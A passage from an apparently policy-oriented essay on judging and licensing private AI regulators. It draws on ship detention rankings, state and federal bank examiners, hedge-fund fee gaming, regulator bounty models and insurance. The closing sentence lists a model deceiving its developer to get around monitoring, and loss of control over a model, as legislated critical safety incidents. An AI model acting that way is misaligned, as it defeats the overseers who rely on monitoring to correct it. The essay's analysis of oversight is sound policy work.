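which the table rounds to 10. Eleven is above it, so the society ranks as low. A society that just met the yardstick would have 11 or more detentions about 2% of the time.

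The Paris MoU then measures how far a society is over the limit by raising the yardstick one percentage point at a time. With a 3% yardstick, the upper limit for 273 inspections is 13.3. The Bulgarian figure of 11 lies about 35% of the way from 9.8 to 13.3, so its "excess factor" is 1.35.

With 273 inspections, the test would catch a society with a true rate of 5% about four times in five. With 60, the minimum, the upper limit is three detentions, and the true rate would have to be about 9% for the test to catch the society as often. Large societies are much easier to judge. DNV had 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, a rate of 0.14%, while the yardstick allowed for 367.

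The ranking makes an odd exception for clean records. Intermaritime Certification Services had no detentions in 78 inspections, and the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping had none in 146. For both, the formula gives a lower limit below zero, so no result from that many inspections could show a detention rate significantly better than 2%. The table prints the limit as 0 and ranks both as high. By the rule of three, 78 inspections without a detention exclude only rates above 3.8%, nearly twice the 2% yardstick. A society with a detention rate of exactly 2% would have a 21% chance of no detentions in 78 inspections. Under the formula, a society would need about 180 inspections without a detention to qualify for the high rank.

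The ranking formula takes no account of which kinds of ship a society certifies, although inspectors detained 6.8% of general cargo ships in 2025 and only 2.0% of container ships. If several societies have issued certificates for the same ship, one inspection counts for each of them. Inspectors also choose ships partly by risk, and IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* notes that the new rankings feed into ships' risk profiles from 1 July 2026. A poor rank may therefore affect which of a society's ships they board.

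It is less certain that detentions predict shipwrecks. The equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific claims in its annual report that the casualty rate has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But two rates that both change steadily over the years will correlate whether or not one affects the other. The claim also concerns shipping as a whole, so it doesn't show that a classification society with more detentions goes on to lose more ships.

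Even so, the ranking separates a handful of weak societies from the large, reliable ones every year, which counts of shipwrecks could not do. A bad rank mostly leads to extra attention from inspectors, which suits the strength of the evidence.

### Two examiners for one bank

In the United States, a bank with a state charter answers to both state and federal supervisors. Comparing the two is difficult because banks choose their charters, so a supervisor with many weak banks may be lax or may attract weak banks. The same difficulty arises with private AI regulators, whose clients choose them.

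Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem. Since the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of these banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of its system, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The comparison works because the timetable sets the date of each visit regardless of the bank's condition. Each bank is compared with itself, so its size, managers and appetite for risk are the same whichever examiner arrives. Its condition changes between visits, but across thousands of visits neither type of examiner should systematically find banks in worse shape. If federal examiners still give lower marks on average, the difference must come from the examiners.

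Bank examiners use CAMELS ratings to score a bank on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, with higher numbers being worse. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes a study of examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with assets under $10 billion and a rating of 3 or better. When the article was written, the FDIC was examining 4,193 state-chartered banks and the Federal Reserve 826.

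Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management, the score that depends most on the examiner's judgment. After federal exams, banks reported more bad loans and higher capital. Some banks put their accounts in order before a federal exam, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

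Agarwal and colleagues considered whether the rotation might be a sensible division of labour, in which the state does a quick check and the federal examiner follows with a thorough one. They thought this unlikely, because the states were undoing federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when thorough checks matter most. Concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and staff explained much of the leniency. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a later job in banking.

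A tougher rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one, and the rotation cannot show which examiner was right. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at outcomes, and found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures and costlier ones. This evidence is weaker because states differ in many other ways, and the rotation can't isolate an examiner's effect on failures, since a bank that fails has been under both examiners. Even in an industry with thousands of banks, the convincing evidence came from the ratings, and the failures only supported it.

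### What private AI regulators would have

The comparisons that worked had either many events for each body or two overseers examining the same client. The table shows how many events one body could expect in the period under review.

| Body and event | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register, detentions at the 2% yardstick | 235 |
| Bulgarian Register, detentions at the 2% yardstick | 5.5 |
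| Average English hospital trust, surgical never events | 4.7 |
| Colon cancer surgeon with 55 cases, deaths | 1.7 |
| Average English hospital trust, never events with severe harm | 0.32 |
| Lax AI regulator, catastrophes in three years | 0.3 |
| Average thyroid surgeon, deaths | 0.06 |
| Rigorous AI regulator, catastrophes in three years | 0.03 |

AI catastrophes, like deaths from thyroid surgery, are too rare to show which regulators are lax. An agency could compare regulators more reliably by checking their work directly, as port inspectors do. Its own staff would test models that a private regulator had approved and count how often they found a fault that the regulator should have caught. If rigorous regulators let through a serious fault in 2% of approvals and lax ones in 5%, about 270 tests per regulator would usually be enough to spot a lax one.

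Those tests would have to be reasonably independent, which is harder to achieve for AI than for ships. In 2025, port inspectors' 27 inspections of ships certified by Intermaritime covered 26 different ships. A private regulator with two clients would need ten tests of each client every year to reach the Paris minimum of 60 in three years, and all 60 would concern the same two companies' methods. The agency would learn more about those companies than about how the regulator would handle a third.

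The agency would also have to adjust for how risky each client is, which the Paris formula doesn't do for ships. Otherwise regulators would have a reason to avoid difficult clients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in New York, which publishes the results of heart bypass surgery. Two-thirds of the heart surgeons surveyed said they would be less willing to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky operation whose results were not public. Similarly, only the least careful regulators might want a developer of the most capable models as a client.

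Rotation would suit a small industry better, because differences between the regulators' clients would not affect the comparison. Suppose two regulators examined the same ten developers in alternate years and rated them on one scale, with half the developers starting under each. If the regulators were equally strict, each developer would be as likely to get its lower rating from one as from the other. If one regulator gave the lower rating to nine or more of the ten, the p-value would be 0.02. This would take two years, whereas collecting nine catastrophes would take 82 years on average.

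If all five regulators took turns examining each developer annually, every developer would have been examined by every regulator after five years. Because there would be ten pairs of regulators to compare, each comparison would need to meet a 0.5% significance level, which would require one regulator to be harsher than the other on all ten developers. This test would miss small differences but would detect a regulator that approved nearly everything.

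The verification bodies in Connecticut's pilot might have no common rating scale, since each proposes its own metrics. Clients in a regulatory market also choose their regulators, whereas the bank comparison worked because the law set the timetable. Agarwal and colleagues went on to link lenient ratings to bank failures, but the agency could not do the same because it would have no catastrophes to compare with the ratings. It would know which regulators were lenient, but would have to judge by other means how much the leniency mattered.

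## Deciding on a licence when the record cannot settle it

When a licence comes up for renewal, the agency has to decide even if it can learn almost nothing from the record. Keeping the regulator and replacing it both have downsides, and the agency can compare the two options by multiplying each possible loss by its probability.

### What keeping a lax regulator costs

Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. A lax regulator's clients then cause expected losses of $100 million a year, and a rigorous regulator's clients $10 million. If the agency thinks a regulator has a 50% chance of being lax, keeping it adds an expected $45 million a year in losses compared with having a rigorous one. After 18 months without a catastrophe, that chance falls to 47% and the extra loss to $42 million a year. If the agency had started from 20%, the extra loss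 after the same record would be $16 million a year, so the agency's initial estimate affects the result far more than the record does.

The agency can't replace the regulator with one it knows to be rigorous, however. If one in five available regulators is lax, as in the running example, the replacement has a 20% chance of being lax too. Over a three-year licence, replacing a regulator that has probability p of being lax saves

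(p − 0.2) × $270 million

before the cost of the change itself.

| Record over three years | Chance that the regulator is lax | Expected saving from replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 16% | −$11 million |
| One catastrophe | 66% | $123 million |
| Two catastrophes | 95% | $203 million |

A new regulator has to hire staff and learn how its clients work, and oversight may be weak in the meantime. Six months of lax oversight would cost an expected $45 million more than six months of rigorous oversight. If the handover costs that much, the agency should replace a regulator only if its chance of being lax is above about 37%. The chance is above that threshold after one catastrophe, but not after a clean record.

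These results depend on how common lax regulators are. If only one in 50 were lax, a single catastrophe would raise the chance that this regulator is lax from 2% to 13%, and replacing it would save $31 million, less than the handover would cost. If nine in ten were lax, the replacement would probably be lax too, and the saving would be only $23 million. A catastrophe therefore gives the agency most reason to act when it was unsure beforehand whether the regulator was lax.

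The $1 billion is also a minimum. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.36, the average loss among events above $1 billion is 1.36/0.36, or $3.8 billion. All the expected losses are then 3.8 times as large, so handover costs matter less. A lower exponent would raise the average further.

The agency can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to pay to learn more. After three clean years, the regulator still has a 16% chance of being lax. If an inspection could settle the question, the agency would replace a lax regulator and save 0.8 × $270 million − $45 million, or $171 million. A 16% chance of saving that much makes the inspection worth up to $27 million. Few inspections would be that conclusive, but a fraction of that sum would still pay for a lot of testing.

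### Three default rules

A legislature may write a default rule into the law instead of having the agency do this calculation for each regulator. The table compares three such rules for a three-year licence. "Shown" here means the record is at least 19 times as probable under one kind of regulator as under the other, the same standard used earlier for the sequential test.

| Rule | Lax regulators that keep their licence | Rigorous regulators that lose it |
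|---|---|---|
| Renew unless shown lax | 96% | 0.04% |
| Revoke after any catastrophe | 74% | 3% |
| Refuse unless shown rigorous | 0% | 100% |

Under "renew unless shown lax", a regulator loses its licence only if its clients cause two catastrophes within three years. Nearly every lax regulator passes this test. If the count of catastrophes restarts each term, 86% of them would still have their licences after 12 years.

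Revoking a licence after any catastrophe does better, since only 30% of lax regulators would keep theirs for 12 years. However, in a group of four rigorous regulators, one would lose its licence about every 25 years. The rule still looks worthwhile financially. It is 22 percentage points more likely than the first rule to remove a lax regulator, which saves an expected $60 million over the next licence term if a rigorous regulator takes over.

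However, the calculation assumes that regulators behave the same under either rule. If a regulator lost its licence after a single catastrophe, whatever the cause, it would want to avoid the developers of the most capable models, who probably need rigorous oversight most. It would also have a strong incentive to argue that an event fell below the threshold or that the model had contributed little to it.

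If regulators were judged on their records alone, "refuse unless shown rigorous" would close all of them, because each would need 33 clean years to meet the standard. The rule makes sense only if regulators can also use other evidence, as applicants for a first licence generally do. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, an applicant gets a licence only if the government finds every element of its plan adequate. The plan must set out the applicant's benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would make developers correct the problems it finds.

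### The revocation clauses

Neither Connecticut's law nor the FRONTIER Act makes a catastrophe alone grounds for revoking a licence. In Connecticut, the harm must also expose a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. The harm need not be catastrophic, so this rule can also apply to common harms.

The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules listing the findings that require revocation. The list must include these six:

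- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it breaks its other obligations under the Act

Only the fourth concerns results, and it does not depend on counting catastrophes. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model can therefore fail the standard without harming anyone, or meet it and still cause a catastrophe, because an acceptable risk need not be zero.

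The exception for an IVO whose client ignored its recommended corrections applies only to the fourth finding, and the IVO must prove that it qualifies. Connecticut's clause instead leaves it to the commissioner to identify the deficiency. If the evidence about an IVO's methods is evenly balanced, the IVO would probably keep its approval in Connecticut. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would lose its licence if the government had already found that its models failed the standard.

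The exception protects an IVO whose client ignores its recommendations, but not one that tests a model competently and misses an attack nobody had thought of. That IVO never identified the failure, so its only defence would be that the model's risk was acceptable given what anyone could have known at the time. The exception also gives IVOs a reason to fill their reports with every weakness they can imagine, in case one later matters. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this to some extent, since vague warnings would not qualify.

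Under the fifth finding, an IVO with 20 clean years would lose its licence if its methods no longer worked on current models. The government would not have to wait for a catastrophe to reveal the problem.

### What an investigation adds

The regulator with one catastrophe in three years has a 66% chance of being lax. Suppose investigators then examine how it tested the model, and would find a serious fault in the work of 80% of lax regulators and 20% of rigorous ones. Finding a fault multiplies the odds of laxness by four, which raises the chance to 88%. If they find none, the odds are divided by four and the chance falls to 32%. Replacing the regulator is the better choice only above 37%, so the investigation can change the decision from replacing it to keeping it.

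It can also separate the regulator's mistakes from the developer's, which incident counts cannot do when each regulator has two clients. Emails and test logs would show whether the developer concealed a result or the regulator never asked for it.

Hindsight can mislead investigators, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and every safety file contains remarks that look like warnings after a death. Suppose hindsight led investigators to find serious faults in 60% of rigorous regulators' work and 90% of lax regulators' work. Finding such faults would then raise the probability that a regulator was lax only from 66% to 74%. If the agency revoked the licence whenever investigators found them, 60% of the rigorous regulators that had a catastrophe would lose their licences, instead of 20%.

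The agency can reduce hindsight bias by judging documents written before the event. The FRONTIER Act would help supply them, because IVOs file a plan when they apply and assessment reports after that. Reviewers could also read reports from all five regulators for the same period, with the names removed, and mark the serious faults before learning which report concerned the model that failed. The expert panels that the bill provides for, to advise on revoking licences, could work this way. After a famous disaster, though, hiding the names would be difficult because reviewers might recognise the model from its description.

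### Fund managers who hide their risk

So far, we have assumed that each regulator is either rigorous or lax. In practice, a regulator chooses how hard to work based on what the agency rewards. Investors face a similar problem with hedge funds, which often report their gains and losses without disclosing how they make them. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, showed that no pay scheme based only on a history of returns can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones.

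The argument rests on the fact that a fund manager can fake skill by selling options, contracts that pay the buyer a fixed sum if, say, the stock market falls below a certain level. He invests the money he receives for them. If the market doesn't fall that far, the fund's return looks unusually good. If it does, the payout wipes the fund out. To beat a safe investment by 10% in a year, the manager sells options with at most a one in eleven chance of paying out. He can go ten years without a payout with a probability of 1/1.1^10, or about 39%, and until the crash his record is identical to that of a manager who really earns an extra 10%.

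A lax regulator's figures are nearly the same as the manager's. Its chance of a catastrophe each year is 9.5%, compared with the manager's 9.1% chance of a crash, and its chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 37%.

The working paper *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of a $100 million fund that pays its manager 2% of its value each year and 20% of its gains. Over ten years, the fake manager can expect more than $40 million in fees, and the skilled one earns more than $80 million. Holding back the 20% until the tenth year does not deter the fake manager, because growth from fake gains increases his bonus by exactly enough to offset the chance that the fund crashes first. The expected value of that final payment alone is $43 million.

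Penalties do no better, because any deposit large enough to keep out fake managers also keeps out skilled ones. If a manager has to deposit $10 million, which he loses if the fund crashes, a skilled manager could instead invest that money himself and turn it into $25.9 million over the ten years, measured against the safe investment. He will take the job only if his fees exceed $15.9 million. The fake manager has a 39% chance of collecting the fees and a 61% chance of losing the deposit, so he also comes out ahead on average if the fees exceed $15.9 million.

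The first part of this argument applies fully to regulators. A lax regulator produces a clean record without any trick, by doing less work. Foster and Young also note that investors lose just as much if the manager is fooling himself. Likewise, a regulator that sincerely believes in its weak tests is just as dangerous as a cynical one. Foster and Young warn that low entry costs and high expected rewards could flood the market with unskilled managers. In a regulatory market, lax regulators would also be cheaper to run and could undercut rigorous ones.

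The result about penalties doesn't apply to regulators. It depends on a skilled manager being able to earn more by investing the deposit himself, and a rigorous regulator has no special talent for investing. A deposit costs rigorous and lax regulators the same interest, but the lax one is far more likely to lose the deposit.

A large enough deposit would make laxness unprofitable for a regulator. Its chance of a catastrophe in a given year rises from 1.0% to 9.5% if it becomes lax, so the deposit has to exceed the yearly saving from laxness divided by 0.085, or about 12 times that saving. If cutting corners saved $5 million a year, a deposit of about $59 million would be enough. If the lax regulator's rate were only double the rigorous one's, the deposit would have to be about $500 million, probably more than a testing company could raise. No deposit would deter a regulator that doesn't realise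 it is lax.

Postponed pay can also work better for regulators than for fund managers. Suppose the agency held back part of each year's fee for ten years and kept it if a catastrophe occurred in that time. A rigorous regulator would have a 90% chance of receiving the money, and a lax one would have a 37% chance. The lax regulator can't make up the difference, because its held-back fees don't grow with its fake success.

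A licence also works like a deposit, since a regulator that loses it loses its future profits. If the agency revoked licences after any catastrophe, the threat would deter regulators from cutting corners as long as those profits were worth more than 12 years of the savings from doing so. But Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost, which would reduce their profits and so weaken the threat.

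Foster and Young conclude in their 2010 paper that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not prevent abuse unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. For a private regulator, that would mean disclosing its methods to the agency.

### Paying regulators to catch unsafe developers

An agency might try to avoid the problem by rewarding regulators for what they catch. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han tested this idea in *Both eyes open* with a model in which 50 regulators and 50 AI companies learn by copying whoever is doing better.

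Companies compete in pairs to release a new AI system. A company that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, but it risks a disaster. Regulators first decide whether to be high-quality or low-quality, and the companies see which kind they have before deciding whether to be safe. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A low-quality regulator catches nobody. Being high-quality costs the regulator 1 unit more per company it oversees, and the government can pay it 1.2 units per company.

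Under the bounty scheme, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under the other scheme, called vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit per company when companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

| Scheme | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
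|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies act safely under a high-quality regulator, which then catches nobody and loses money. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. With vigilant payments, many regulators become high-quality, though not all. But if companies get used to being safe whoever oversees them, low-quality regulators also keep their payments, and some regulators cut their spending until unsafe behaviour returns.

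Generous payments also have the drawback of keeping regulators strict even where the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster development. A government regulating companies directly, with the same 60% detection rate, would prevent more unsafe behaviour than the regulatory market but would slow low-risk development much more. The government is too strict here partly because the comparison assumes it never relaxes its effort.

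For licensing, the most important assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it found out only some of the time, a low-quality regulator would often keep its payment. With payments of 1.2 units, being high-quality is profitable only if the government discovers more than 83% of the misses. If the government learned of misses only from catastrophes, at the rates in the running example, the payment would have to be about 12 times the extra cost of quality. The deposit would have to be the same multiple, because taking back a payment deters a regulator in the same way as seizing a deposit.

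*Both eyes open* acknowledges most of this. It states that vigilant incentives need a government able to monitor AI companies independently, that nobody knows in advance what detection rate regulators would achieve, and that its model leaves out collusion between regulators and companies. The 2024 version adds that the government would have to monitor AI incidents, and that the scheme's benefits weaken when there are only about ten AI companies. Laws on frontier models may well cover about that many.

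The bounty result also applies to records of lesser incidents. An agency that renewed licences according to how many problems each regulator had reported would in effect be offering a bounty.

### Insurance

Some critics of IVOs want to give the job to organisations with their own money at stake. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own capital if it misjudged a developer's risk. A separate LawAI essay adds that insurers profit directly from any reduction in risk after they issue a policy. Car insurers, for example, have paid for safety training and research into better headlights.

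Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts, such as monitoring clients or refusing risky ones, outweigh this effect. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, since the market does little to punish companies for such harm.

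Trout would make insurance mandatory for developers only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a developer set up its own private insurer. He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

But insurers would have no more catastrophes to learn from than a licensing agency would. Suppose an insurer covered all of one regulator's clients for $1 billion and thought the regulator had a 20% chance of being lax. The fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, would be $28 million a year. Three clean years would cut it to $24 million, while one catastrophe in three years would raise it to $69 million. Because a clean record hardly changes the premium, the insurer has to judge the risk by some other means.

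A Lawfare article draws on the history of cyber insurance to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in ways that make companies reduce them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way of verifying their customers' precautions. According to *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter AI Central, major insurers think that there is too little data on AI risks and that too many losses could happen at once, though some specialist insurers will write narrow policies.

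An insurer could also behave like Foster and Young's fake manager, who in effect sold cheap insurance against a crash. If the insurer underpriced its policies, it would win customers and report profits for years before a catastrophe bankrupted it. The clients of four rigorous regulators and one lax one would pay fair premiums totalling $140 million a year, so a single $1 billion loss would use up about seven years of premiums. The government would therefore have to supervise the insurer's capital and prices, and it would have just as few catastrophes to judge them by.

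Even so, an insurer has one advantage over a regulator that developers pay. It has a reason to look closely at its clients now, because it will have to pay if it misjudges their risk. But it can lose no more than its capital, which would not cover the largest catastrophes, so it has less reason to guard against those in full.

Trout (2024) also proposed that the government sell the cover itself, at prices that depend on risk, and require developers of models above a certain size to buy it. This would let the government influence developers without going through insurers. But the price would again depend on a judgement of the risk, this time an official's.

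### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that AI developers issue them, perhaps because a law requires it. If a developer had to pay more interest after changing regulators, the agency would learn that investors distrusted the new one. It would learn this long before any catastrophe, but investors would have few facts to judge by unless the developer or its regulator disclosed more.

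Another Lawfare article proposes shared liability for developers. If one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power and revenue. Each developer would then have a reason to care how well its rivals were regulated. If one of ten equally risky developers caused a $1 billion loss and could pay none of it, the other nine would each owe about $111 million. The formula wouldn't help to judge regulators, though, because computing power and revenue don't measure the quality of oversight.

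### Who chooses the regulator, and for how long it answers

The government could stop developers from choosing their regulators. If it assigned developers at random, a regulator would gain no clients by being lenient and couldn't turn away the riskiest developers. This would take effect on the first day, without waiting for catastrophes to count. Rotating developers among regulators would do the same, and would let each new regulator check its predecessor's work, much as state and federal bank examiners do in the United States.

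Both methods would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. Regulators that could not win clients would have less reason to develop cheaper or better tools, unless the government paid for results in some other way. Rotation would also lose knowledge, since a new regulator might need months to understand a developer's systems. Random assignment would not make the counts much fairer either. With ten developers split evenly among five regulators, the two riskiest developers would have a one in nine chance of getting the same regulator.

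A longer period of liability would help with harms that take time to appear. Suppose the delay between an approval and the catastrophe it let through is exponentially distributed with a mean of two years. About half of the catastrophes resulting from a three-year licence would then happen after the licence had ended. If the regulator stayed liable for three more years, the period would cover nearly nine in ten. The agency would have to hold a deposit or require insurance throughout those extra years, because it could not otherwise penalise a regulator that had closed.

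Advocates of private regulation mostly rely on evidence that arrives sooner. Hadfield and Clark would have experts judge the methods of red-teaming companies. The FRONTIER Act's "critical safety incidents" include events that could happen without killing anyone, such as theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.
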